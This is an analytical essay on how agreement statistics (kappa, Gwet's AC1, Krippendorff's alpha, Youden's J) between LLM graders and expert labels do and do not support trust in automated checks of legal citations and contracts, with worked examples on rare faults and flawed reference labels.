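# Agreement between LLM graders and human experts as a basis for confidence in automated checks

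## Automated checks and the argument from agreement

A grader is a language model prompted to give a verdict or a score on a piece of AI output. Research papers mostly call it an "LLM judge" (LLM stands for large language model), but that name is awkward in law, where "judge" already has another meaning. An automated check is one grader's verdict on one item, such as a citation in a brief or a clause in a contract. The grader either passes the item or flags it as faulty. A fault is a real error in the item, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

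People who deploy LLM graders usually test them by having lawyers, doctors or other experts judge a set of items, running the grader on the same items, and counting how often the verdicts match. If they match on 90% of the items, people tend to cite that figure as a reason to believe the grader's verdicts on items that no expert has read. That inference depends on several premises, any of which can be false without changing the 90%.

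### What a grader receives and returns

A grader usually receives the item, a source text to check it against, and a rubric, meaning written instructions that define a pass. It returns a verdict, sometimes a score on a scale, and often a few sentences explaining why.

American lawyers cite a case by volume and first page, and often add a "pinpoint", the exact page that supports their point. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gives the example "Due process requires notice reasonably calculated to apprise interested parties," followed by a reference to *Mullane*, 339 U.S. 306, 314. The case starts on page 306 of volume 339, and the support should be on page 314. In Verma's tests, the grader receives the paragraph containing the citation, with tags around the citation, and the text of the cited page, or the whole opinion if there is no pinpoint. It answers yes or no on whether the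 cited authority supports the proposition, and gives a rationale.

Page 314 of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950) supports the claim that due process requires "notice reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances, to apprise interested parties". If an author cites page 309 instead, the grader should flag the citation. That page describes the newspaper notice that the bank had published but doesn't state what due process requires, so a grader that checks only the topic will miss the error. Page 318 is harder to judge because the Court repeats there that "notice must be such as is reasonably calculated to reach interested parties". A strict cite-checker would ask for page 314 and a lenient one would accept 318, so two competent lawyers can disagree unless the rubric defines support precisely.

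For a contract clause, the source text is often the company's own drafting rules, which lawyers call a playbook. Under a sample rule in a template from Ironclad, a contract-software company, an acceptable liability clause caps liability, ties the cap to the fees paid, and rules out unlimited liability apart from standard exceptions such as fraud. This rule can be applied to a clause in *RCBSF* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for revising contracts. In the clause, a supplier promised to indemnify its client against all claims, whatever the cause. The system's first rewrite narrowed the promise to direct losses from the supplier's negligence, but an internal audit rejected it because it had no cap. The final version limited total liability to the previous twelve months' fees and excluded indirect losses, and the audit accepted it.

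That accepted clause is less clear-cut under Ironclad's sample rule, because it has no exception for fraud and the rule could be read as either requiring the standard exceptions or only permitting them. The lawyers who wrote a rule like this would know which they meant, but a grader has only the wording.

Many products return more than pass or flag. Anthropic's *Claude for legal teams* describes a clause check with four outcomes (standard, fallback, deviation, missing), each with the quoted wording beside the company's position. In banking, *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) reports 396 checks (36 rules on each of 11 applications). Some came back as "missing information", mainly because the rule referred to a document that the grader could not open. To compute agreement on pass and flag, someone must first decide how to classify results such as "fallback"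 and "missing information", and that decision can change the agreement figure.

A grader's explanations need to be tested separately from its scores. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) asked experts in shipping rules to review both. The experts agreed with one another in 96% of cases on whether the score was valid, but in only 66% on whether the explanation was precise, plausible or incorrect. Good agreement on scores is therefore weak evidence for the explanations, which a busy lawyer may well rely on.

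### Why lawyers and courts want automated checks

The volume of AI-drafted text is growing faster than the number of people qualified to read it. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints from US federal civil cases and found that the share containing AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. People without a lawyer brought about 11% of cases for two decades, but 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. By mid-2025, the number of docket entries in the first 180 days of their cases had risen 158% above its pre-AI level. Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that AI caused the surge, but they point out that courts cannot add judges themselves because only Congress can create these federal judgeships.

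State courts show a similar rise. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from November 2026, estimates that more than a third of the Santa Clara County complaints examined for 2026 were drafted with AI assistance, up from near zero in 2022. I would not rely heavily on any single figure of this kind.

 The same researchers found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of a single set of complaints, depending on its settings.

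Checking all this by hand is slow. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes verifying case citations as largely manual work for attorneys, law clerks and judges. The study compared eight generations of ChatGPT models up to late 2025 and found that newer ones put more citations in each document and drew on less famous cases, which take longer to verify. The workload can therefore grow even while the error rate falls. Missing an error can also be expensive. A federal court charged an Oregon lawyer $109,700 in sanctions and costs over AI-generated errors in a filing, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

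The usual measure of the problem is a database of court decisions worldwide involving AI-fabricated material, kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put its total at 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. By November 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a guide from the non-profit Free Law Project, put it at more than 2,000. Most of these decisions concerned people representing themselves, but more than 800 involved licensed lawyers. Six days after the guide, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gave the count as 2,334.

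These are counts of decisions, and with a few exceptions Charlotin includes only those in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on fabricated material, so fabrications that nobody caught are missing. The trend has also reversed. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline, and does not think the total is large, all things considered. Science also has a problem with fabricated references, on a larger scale. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were to works that do not exist.

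Invented cases are easy to detect, since a database lookup can find them without a grader. To detect a real case that does not support the point, Hicks recommends "a careful read of the cited case". People hope to hand this laborious reading to graders.

### The argument from agreement

Developers test whether a grader can do the reading by assembling a validation set of items that already have a reference label, the verdict they treat as correct. The reference label may be an expert label, meaning the verdict of one qualified human, or come from a panel. Panel members who disagree can discuss the item or send it to a further expert, a process called adjudication. A label can also come from how the item was made, as when Verma changes a page number and labels the result faulty. The agreement rate is the share of items on which the grader's verdict matches the reference label. Many papers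 also report kappa, a coefficient that discounts matches expected by chance.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) is a typical case. On three kinds of score, its graders agreed with the pooled labels of five experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and the paper concludes that this "supports using the judges to score the benchmark at scale". *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) used a grader on 480 responses because human scoring would have taken too much time and money. Its author, an econometrics expert, scored some of the responses blind and matched the grader on 90% of them.

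Spelled out, the reasoning has four premises:

1. The experts' labels are right, or the best available.
2. The statistic reflects the errors that matter.
3. The validation set is large enough.
4. New cases resemble the validated ones.

Therefore the measured agreement may be reported as confidence in the check.

Studies often assume that the labels are correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat human evaluation as the truth and assume that human disagreement is absent or already resolved. This is reasonable for a statistical method, which needs a starting assumption, but page 318 of *Mullane* shows how easily the assumption fails for a legal question. Verma did test the constructed labels, by asking three legal analysts to label a sample without seeing them. The analysts matched the labels 88% of the time on court opinions and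 84% on briefs. If the analysts were right wherever they differed from the labels, even a perfect grader scored against those labels would seem to err on more than one item in ten.

An agreement rate gives a missed fault and a false alarm the same weight, though a false alarm may mean ten minutes of extra reading and a missed fault may lead to a sanction. Sensitivity, the share of real faults that the grader flags, and specificity, the share of sound items that it passes, measure the two kinds of error separately. Separating them matters most when the base rate, the share of items that are faulty, is low. If 2% of citations are faulty, a grader that passes everything will agree with a perfect expert on 98% of them without catching a single fault.

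The choice of scale can matter as much. In *RECITE* (2026), ten experts rated revised eligibility criteria that a grader had also scored. Kappa between the grader and the experts was 0.69 on a 0–4 scale and 0.29 on an accept-or-reject verdict. *RECITE* calls the first "substantial" and the second "fair". It keeps the 0–4 scale as its main measure because the grader's kappa on that scale falls within the range that the experts reach with one another. That is a reasonable choice for a benchmark, but the lower figure is the relevant one for someone who has to accept or reject each item.

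In one example from Lee and colleagues, a validation set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers must contain about 200 labelled items to narrow the true share of correct answers to an interval of ten percentage points. Verma's analysts labelled 23 citations from each collection, so changing a single label would move one analyst's agreement rate by more than four points. Even a random sample of 200 citations would contain only about four faults at a 2% base rate, which is far too few to estimate sensitivity.

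The last premise is that an agreement figure measured on one set of items holds for another. The 90% agreement in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* came from one model's responses in one condition, and the paper warns that this figure does not fully guarantee validity elsewhere. In law, the next batch may come from another jurisdiction, another type of document or a newer drafting model. If invented cases kept getting rarer but misread ones did not, a grader whose agreement was measured mostly on invented cases would have a harder mix of errors to detect, and the old figure would overstate how well it agrees with experts.

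### Three meanings of confidence

Even if all four premises hold, "confidence in the check" can mean confidence in the grader as an instrument, in a pass rate over many items, or in one verdict. These can differ widely. In an invented example, a grader has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it also agrees with the correct labels 90% of the time. It checks 1,000 citations, of which 20 are faulty, and flags 18 of the faulty citations and 98 of the 980 sound ones.

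Confidence in the instrument is confidence that the grader performs well in general, and the 90% figure is a fair summary of that performance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tests for this by counting a grader as "human-like" if its average kappa with human raters is within one standard deviation of the humans' average kappa with each other. Passing is a reason to choose that grader over one that fails, at least for similar material.

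The grader passes 884 of the 1,000 citations, so the batch's pass rate is 88%, although 98% of the citations are sound. Checking more citations would not close this gap, because it comes from the grader's errors rather than from chance in the sample. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect grader's raw pass rate generally differs from the true rate, and that estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity can be used to correct it.

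For a single verdict, the relevant number is its predictive value, the chance that a given flag or pass is right. Only 18 of the 116 flags are right, about 16%. Of the 884 passes, 882 are right, or 99.8%, though 98% of all the citations in this batch are sound. Some graders also attach a probability to each verdict. Those probabilities are useful if they are well calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the verdicts given 80% confidence are right.

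A firm choosing software can reasonably start from the instrument's 90% agreement rate. A compliance department reporting on a thousand contracts needs the corrected pass rate, and a lawyer looking at one flagged citation needs the 16% figure. Neither can calculate the figure they need from the agreement rate alone. Both also need to know how the grader's errors divide between missed faults and false alarms, and the lawyer needs an estimate of how many faults to expect.

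## Agreement statistics and what each one measures

Most agreement statistics start from a table showing how often each combination of verdicts from two sources occurs. Suppose a developer tests a grader on a validation set of 200 citations, half of them faulty, and the grader gets 90 right in each half.

| Validation set | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 90 | 10 | 100 |
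| Grader passes | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

A law firm then runs this grader, with its sensitivity and specificity still at 90%, on the batch of 1,000 citations described earlier.

| In use | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Grader passes | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The agreement rate measures only how often two raters give the same verdict. It is (90 + 90) / 200 in the validation set and (18 + 882) / 1,000 in use, or 90% both times. The two rates match only because the grader is equally accurate on faulty and sound citations. If it caught 60% of faults instead of 90%, its agreement rate would be 75% on the validation set but 89% in use, where few citations are faulty.

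Two raters can also agree often just because both favor the same answer, whatever the case. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* has an invented example in which observer A says yes to 20 of 100 cases. Observer B also says yes to 20, including ten that A said yes to, while observer C says no to all 100. B and C each agree with A on 80 cases.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa distinguishes B from C. Its formula is:

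kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement rate. Pe is the agreement rate expected if each rater flagged items at random, at their own overall rate. Kappa therefore measures how far the raters get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement. It is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that. B's kappa with A is 0.38, and C's is 0.

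In the validation set, the grader and the reference labels each flag half the items. By chance they would both flag a quarter of the items and both pass another quarter, so Pe is 0.5 and kappa is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.80. In use, the grader flags 11.6% of items, but only 2% are faulty:

Pe = (0.116 × 0.02) + (0.884 × 0.98) = 0.869

kappa = (0.900 − 0.869) / (1 − 0.869) = 0.24

The grader has not become worse. Its kappa would be 0.59 if 10% of the citations were faulty and 0.43 if 5% were. A kappa of 0.24 is also what a grader with 62% sensitivity and 62% specificity, not much better than a coin toss, would get on the validation set. A kappa of 0.24 is not enough to tell these two graders apart without the base rate.

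Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the observed disagreement, and De is the disagreement expected if all the raters' labels were pooled and reassigned at random. Alpha is the proportion by which Do is lower than De. It can handle more than two raters, missing labels and graded scores, which makes it popular for large labelling projects. With two raters and a pass-or-flag verdict, it behaves much like kappa. In use, Do is 0.10 and De is about 0.127, so alpha is 0.21.

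Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that these coefficients estimate chance agreement badly when one verdict dominates. Gwet assumes that raters guess only some of the time, when they cannot tell where an item belongs, and that a guess matches the other rater's verdict half the time. To estimate how often raters guess, Gwet looks at how evenly the verdicts split. If p is the average of the two raters' flag rates, the estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an even split and close to 0 when nearly every verdict is the same. Chance agreement is half of that:

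Pe = 2p(1 − p)

AC1 = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

In the validation set, p is 0.5, so Pe is 0.5 and AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. In use, p is (0.116 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.068, so Pe is 0.127 and AC1 is (0.900 − 0.127) / (1 − 0.127) = 0.89. AC1 measures the agreement left after removing lucky guesses, assuming that raters who give one verdict most of the time are rarely guessing.

### A grader that passes everything

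Suppose the firm replaces its grader with a program that passes everything unread. At this base rate, the program reaches 98% agreement. Its chance agreement under kappa is (0 × 0.02) + (1 × 0.98) = 0.98, so kappa is 0. For AC1, p is 0.01 and Pe is 0.0198, so the coefficient is (0.98 − 0.0198) / (1 − 0.0198) = 0.98.

| Statistic | Working grader, validation set | Working grader, in use | Passes everything, in use |
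|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% | 98% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The agreement rate and AC1 both rank the useless program above the working grader. AC1 fails because Gwet's model allows only two kinds of verdict, random guesses and correct classifications. A program that ignores the items produces neither, but its lopsided verdicts look like those of a careful rater who rarely guesses. Kappa and alpha rank the two correctly, but a developer who required a kappa of at least 0.6 would accept the working grader on the validation set and then reject both it and the useless program in use.

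*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media commentary about AI harms, had two annotators check samples of the output at each stage of an automated pipeline. They judged the vast majority of items correct. Kappa fell to 0.000 in subsets where one annotator gave the same verdict every time, and the study relies on raw agreement and AC1 as evidence of "consistently strong reliability". None of the three statistics shows whether that annotator read every item carefully and found nothing wrong or stopped reading.

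### The dispute over kappa

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described two properties of kappa that they called paradoxes. The better-known one is that raters can agree on nearly all cases and still have a low kappa if one verdict is much more common than the other. The second is that, at the same agreement rate, kappa can be higher for raters who differ more in how often they say yes. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) illustrates the second with pairs of raters who agree on 60% of cases. Kappa is 0.13 when the raters say yes to 60% and 70% of cases, and 0.26 when they say yes to 60% and 30%. So if two LLM graders agree with an expert equally often, the one whose rate of yes verdicts is further from the expert's could have the higher kappa.

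Gwet's main example is a table of 125 people whom two raters classify as having or lacking a trait. The raters agree that 118 have it and disagree about the other seven. Their agreement rate is 94.4%, but Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa and alpha, is −0.03. Gwet considers this counterintuitive, and AC1 for the same table is 0.94. However, one rater said that two people lacked the trait, and the other named five others. If lacking the trait were a fault, the raters would not have agreed on a single fault. Which statistic seems more intuitive depends on whether the rare cases are the ones that matter, as they are in citation checking.

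Kappa's defenders think a low value is correct for such a sample. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) quotes Kraemer and colleagues, who wrote in 2002 that high reliability is very hard to achieve, on any measure, in a very homogeneous population. With 20 faults in 1,000 citations, raters have few chances to show that they can tell faulty citations from sound ones. Vach and Gerke (2023), as summarised in *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), made the related objection that AC1 is based on a different model of chance, so switching from kappa to AC1 means measuring a different quantity rather than correcting kappa.

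In simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao, which *Multi-Label Agreement* also describes, AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. This is a practical advantage when a validation set is small, but a very stable statistic can still give a useless grader the highest score.

*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) makes a broader case against kappa after comparing a range of coefficients on a million two-by-two tables. It favours AC1 and the G index, which for two possible verdicts is twice the agreement rate minus one. But the study uses G as its benchmark, so coefficients that resemble G do well. G contains no information beyond the agreement rate, and it is higher for the program that passes everything (0.96) than for the working grader in use (0.80).

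The clearest evidence for this is a scenario from Shankar and Bangdiwala in which two raters each say no to five cases out of 100, with no case in common. They agree on 90 cases and have an AC1 of 0.89. The working grader has the same agreement rate and AC1 in use, to two decimal places, although it catches 18 of 20 faults and the two raters share none of their rare verdicts. Kappa is −0.05 for the raters and 0.24 for the grader. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another coefficient, the B-statistic, which is the sum of the squared counts of matching verdicts divided by the sum of the products of the corresponding totals. It is also higher for the pass-everything program (0.98) than for the working grader (0.90).

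Critics are right that kappa makes good graders look poor when faults are rare. But AC1 is a bad remedy because it gives poor graders high scores in the same conditions. It is also unclear when researchers should start to worry about kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* suggests turning to AC1 once a single outcome accounts for more than 60% of cases. That seems too early for a grader with 90% sensitivity and specificity, whose kappa is still 0.79 at that point and 0.72 when 80% of the items are sound.

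Replacing kappa with AC1 also makes it harder to describe the result in words. Labels such as "moderate" and "substantial" come from a scale for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1. For one set of psychiatric ratings in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, kappa was 0.565, which the scale would label "moderate", and AC1 was 0.757, which it would label "substantial".

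Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report two figures, one for agreement on positive verdicts and one for agreement on negative ones. Each is twice the number of cases where both raters gave that verdict, divided by the total number of such verdicts from both raters. For flags, the working grader gets (2 × 18) / (116 + 20) = 0.26 and the pass-everything program gets 0. For passes, they get 0.95 and 0.99. The flag figures show that the program finds nothing. The working grader's 0.26 is still low because most of its flags are false alarms.

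### When the reference label counts as the truth

Kappa, alpha and AC1 all treat the two raters alike. If a developer is willing to take the reference labels as correct, there is less reason to correct for chance at all. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, a paper mostly by researchers at Meta, make this argument and recommend a statistic called Youden's J:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

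In the worked example, Youden's J is 0.80 for the working grader on both sets of citations and 0 for the program that passes everything. J does better on this example than any of the agreement coefficients. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks graders in the same order as J.

Ranking graders by J has a drawback, which one of Collot and colleagues' own examples shows. They compare two graders on 1,000 items, 83 of which violate a safety rule. Grader A catches 63 violations with 133 false alarms, and grader B catches 47 with 69 false alarms. J is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B, so they call A the better grader. But kappa is higher for B (0.42, against 0.38 for A), and so is AC1 (0.87, against 0.80). Grader A catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each additional violation caught. A firm facing sanctions for a bad citation would probably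 accept the extra false alarms, but a firm with one overworked cite-checker might not.

J suits Collot and colleagues' goal of comparing how often different models misbehave because, if a grader's error rates are the same for two models, the measured difference between them equals the true difference multiplied by J. They acknowledge that J does not fully describe a grader's errors and advise people to look at the underlying counts as well. J also requires a reference label that can justifiably be treated as the truth, so it cannot show whether two experts agree.

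No single coefficient distinguishes useful graders from useless ones in all conditions. The agreement rate and AC1 fail to do so when faults are rare, kappa and alpha can't be interpreted without the base rate, and J doesn't show the balance between missed faults and false alarms. If developers publish the four counts in the table, readers can calculate whichever statistic they need.

### Graded scores

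When a grader returns a score, it would be odd to treat a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The usual "quadratic" weight for scores a and b on a scale with k points is:

w = 1 − (a − b)² / (k − 1)²

On a five-point scale, a difference of one point earns 0.94 of full credit, two points earn 0.75, and four points earn nothing. Weighted kappa uses the kappa formula with these credits in both Po and Pe, so it measures how close the raters' scores are, relative to chance. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, recommend it for ordered scales, with a minimum of between 20 and 100 cases, depending on the number of points on the scale.

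AC2 extends AC1 in the same way, and *PrivDev* (2026), a study of software privacy labels, pairs it with quadratic weights. Its chance agreement is:

Pe = T / (k(k − 1)) × the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all scores

Here pᵢ is the share of all ratings at score i, and T is the sum of the weights over every possible pair of scores. With two verdicts and no partial credit, AC2 reduces to AC1, so it has the same weakness. If an expert gives 1 to the 20 faulty citations and 5 to the rest, a program that gives 5 to all 1,000 has an AC2 of 0.98.

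Rank correlation measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the items, even if their scores differ. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of items that the raters order the same way minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Some versions adjust for ties.

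Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau depend only on the order of the scores, so a uniform shift doesn't change them. Suppose an expert scores four clauses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a lenient grader scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Rho and tau are both 1, although the grader and the expert never give a clause the same score. If clauses need a 3 to pass, the grader passes the clause that the expert scored 2 and would reject. In a large batch with the same shift, it would pass every such clause.

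Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, found a similar shift, with the model scoring more harshly than the human experts. Sixteen managers and a Claude model scored the same ten AI-written business decisions from 1 to 5. On how well the decisions respected their constraints, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the managers' average, but the model's mean score was 3.20 and the managers' was 4.66. On the quality of the justifications, the correlation was 0.92 and the means were 3.30 and 4.45. The study used the grader to compare decisions made under different conditions, where a constant shift cancels out, but the same grader would be a poor choice for deciding which decisions are good enough to act on.

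### Two legal studies that prefer AC2

Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for the best way to choose a grader for legal research tools at Bloomberg Law. Human experts and six language models, now several generations old, used a four-point scale to rate how relevant retrieved passages were to lawyers' queries. The researchers conclude that alpha can mislead when scores are skewed, and recommend AC2 together with rank correlation. They consider kappa adequate for yes-or-no decisions, despite its problems with skewed data.

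| Grader | Agreement rate | Kappa | Alpha | AC2 (quadratic) | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

The results of Pradhan and colleagues give more support for using several statistics than for choosing AC2 over alpha. LLaMA 2 had the lowest agreement rate of the six models but the second-highest rank correlation, so it ordered passages quite well while rarely giving the experts' score. But GPT-4o came first on every measure, and alpha and AC2 ranked the six models in almost the same order. The study has no independent evidence of which grader was better, and the severe skew it reports is in hallucination ratings, not in these relevance scores. Its appendix also wrongly gives AC2 a denominator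 that shrinks as one score becomes dominant. Alpha's denominator shrinks in that case, but AC2's moves towards 1, which is why AC2 stays high.

The skew was much stronger in *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to break Italian tax-court judgments down into separate legal issues and summarise each one. Two experts with doctorates in tax law then scored the output for 28 issues from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Agreement between the two experts, measured by AC2, was at least 0.93 on every quality. Kappa ranged from 0.74 for legal language down to −0.11 for the form of the summaries, and was undefined for one quality on which both experts gave 5 every time. The paper uses AC2 as its main statistic because kappa is unstable when nearly all the scores are the same, and reports the kappas in an appendix.

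The two experts gave the summaries the same score for form 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Their average scores imply that one expert gave a 4 to four summaries, the other gave a 4 to two different summaries, and all other scores were 5. The AC2 of 0.98 fits their agreement that the summaries were well written, while the kappa of −0.11 fits their disagreement about which ones fell short. Correlation was also −0.11, so it was no more robust than kappa here, which counts against Pradhan and colleagues' suggestion to rely on rank correlation for skewed scores.

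A rater who gave every summary a 5 without reading it would have an AC2 of 0.99 with the first expert, slightly higher than the second expert's. Rank correlation would be undefined because the rater's scores never vary. The AC2 alone would look excellent, but anyone who followed the advice to report both statistics would notice that the correlation was missing. A developer would need a validation set with more badly written summaries to find out whether a grader can spot them.

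## Expert labels as the reference, and how much agreement is enough

All of these statistics compare a grader with reference labels, so a high value is evidence that the grader is accurate only if the labels are right. In law, the labels usually come from experts because there is often nothing better, but expert labels can be wrong in ways that no agreement statistic reveals.

### How reference labels are made

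The reference label that takes the least expert time is one expert's verdict. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) used such labels for cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Software and a lawyer had each picked out passages meant to justify finding a violation, and the study tested whether graders could judge those passages as an expert would. Four legal experts developed the guidelines, labelled three decisions independently, met to resolve their disagreements and revised the guidelines. They then repeated the process on nine more decisions. A single expert then judged 30 sets of passages. The best of three graders reached a kappa of 0.40 with that expert, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. Even with a larger sample, this design could not show how often a second expert would have agreed with the first,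 so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement is due to grader error.

When a panel of experts grades an item, developers usually use the majority verdict or the average score. A majority label doesn't show how close the vote was, so a citation that all three lawyers passed gets the same label as one that passed two to one. Adjudication can correct simple mistakes, such as a lawyer overlooking a footnote. But people also give way to confident or senior colleagues, so agreement after adjudication is poor evidence of how well experts agree independently.

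SummEval, a widely used collection of rated news summaries, shows the size of this effect. Its three experts scored the summaries in two rounds, and in the second they could see each other's first scores. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of their agreement, rose from 0.41 to 0.71. A developer could reasonably use the second-round labels as the reference, but should report 0.41 as the experts' agreement.

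Labels taken from official records can also be wrong. Namazov and colleagues checked two earlier datasets of human rights cases whose labels recorded whether the court had found a violation. In the training portion of the 2019 dataset, only 652 of the 3,549 "no violation" labels were correct. Most of the rest were cases that the court had declared inadmissible, so it had never ruled on whether there was a violation. In others the court had found a violation, but the wording of its conclusion did not match the keywords used to create the labels. A grader that recognised one of those violations would have been marked wrong. The 2021 dataset was much more accurate, with 726 of 762 labels correct.

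### Reliability and validity

Reliability is consistency. A keyword search is perfectly reliable because it gives the same labels every time, and a panel is reliable when its experts agree with each other. Validity means that the labels measure what they are supposed to measure. Suppose three reviewers pass any citation to a page on the right topic. They would all pass the *Mullane* citation to page 309, which does not state the rule, so they would agree perfectly on a wrong label.

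SummEval is useful for studying this problem because two separate panels, three experts and five crowdworkers, rated the same 1,600 summaries. The summaries came from 16 systems that each summarised 100 news articles, and the panels scored them from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had one grader, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, score them too. Across the four qualities, its scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average.

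The obvious explanation is that the crowdworkers were careless, but careless people would not agree with each other. Each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. Researchers often correct for noise in a panel with two formulas. If R₁ is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

If the average of k raters' scores has reliability Rₖ, a perfect grader's correlation with that average can be at most √Rₖ. For coherence, one crowdworker's reliability was 0.49, so the average of five had a reliability of 0.83 and a ceiling of 0.91. Dividing the grader's observed correlation of 0.030 by 0.91 gives 0.033, so noise in the crowdworkers' ratings explains almost none of the grader's low correlation.

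A weak grader does not explain the low correlation with the crowdworkers either. Across six Qwen models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the largest model did.

The experts and crowdworkers seem to have responded to different things. Differences between the systems that wrote the summaries accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers', roughly what chance would produce. The crowdworkers' scores depended more on which article was being summarized. A developer trying to find the best summarization system would learn almost nothing from the crowdworkers' scores, however closely the crowdworkers agreed with one another.

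Narayanan does not claim that the experts were right, and the cause of the split is unknown. The panels had the same instructions, but only the experts had a second round. The result also comes from one dataset and one family of graders. It still shows that "agreement with humans" is incomplete without saying which humans. "90% agreement with lawyers" is incomplete too, because litigators who check citations for a living and contract lawyers working through a backlog might both be consistent while applying different standards.

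### Experts who agree on everything except the faults

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked GPT-5.4 to reason through recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court examines, in four steps, whether the state interfered with expression and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, recorded whether each step was present in 60 responses and scored how thoroughly the model had handled it. Three newer or rival models graded the responses in the same way.

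The students' agreement on whether a step was present was 97%, but kappa was only 0.14. Raina and colleagues consider the agreement strong and call the low kappa a known artefact of nearly every step being present. That is partly right, since kappa falls when one verdict dominates. But their published figures also imply that the students rarely agreed on which steps were missing. The students gave 720 verdicts on 240 steps, and only 13 were "missing", spread over 11 steps. Only two steps were marked missing by a majority of the three students, and none by all three.

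If graders are meant to catch missing steps, this validation set contains almost no agreed faults. The graders matched the students on 96% to 98% of steps, but a program that always answered "present" would have matched the majority on 238 of 240, or 99%.

On thoroughness, alpha was 0.41 among the three graders and 0.09 among the students, but each grader's correlation with the students' average was only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the graders are consistent with "a shared model pattern rather than with human judgment". The scores for individual steps give this some support. For two of the three prompts, the graders gave their lowest scores to the legitimate aim step, while the students gave theirs to the necessity step, which requires the most judgment. On conciseness, however, the graders were no more consistent than the students, with an alpha of 0.08 compared with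 0.11.

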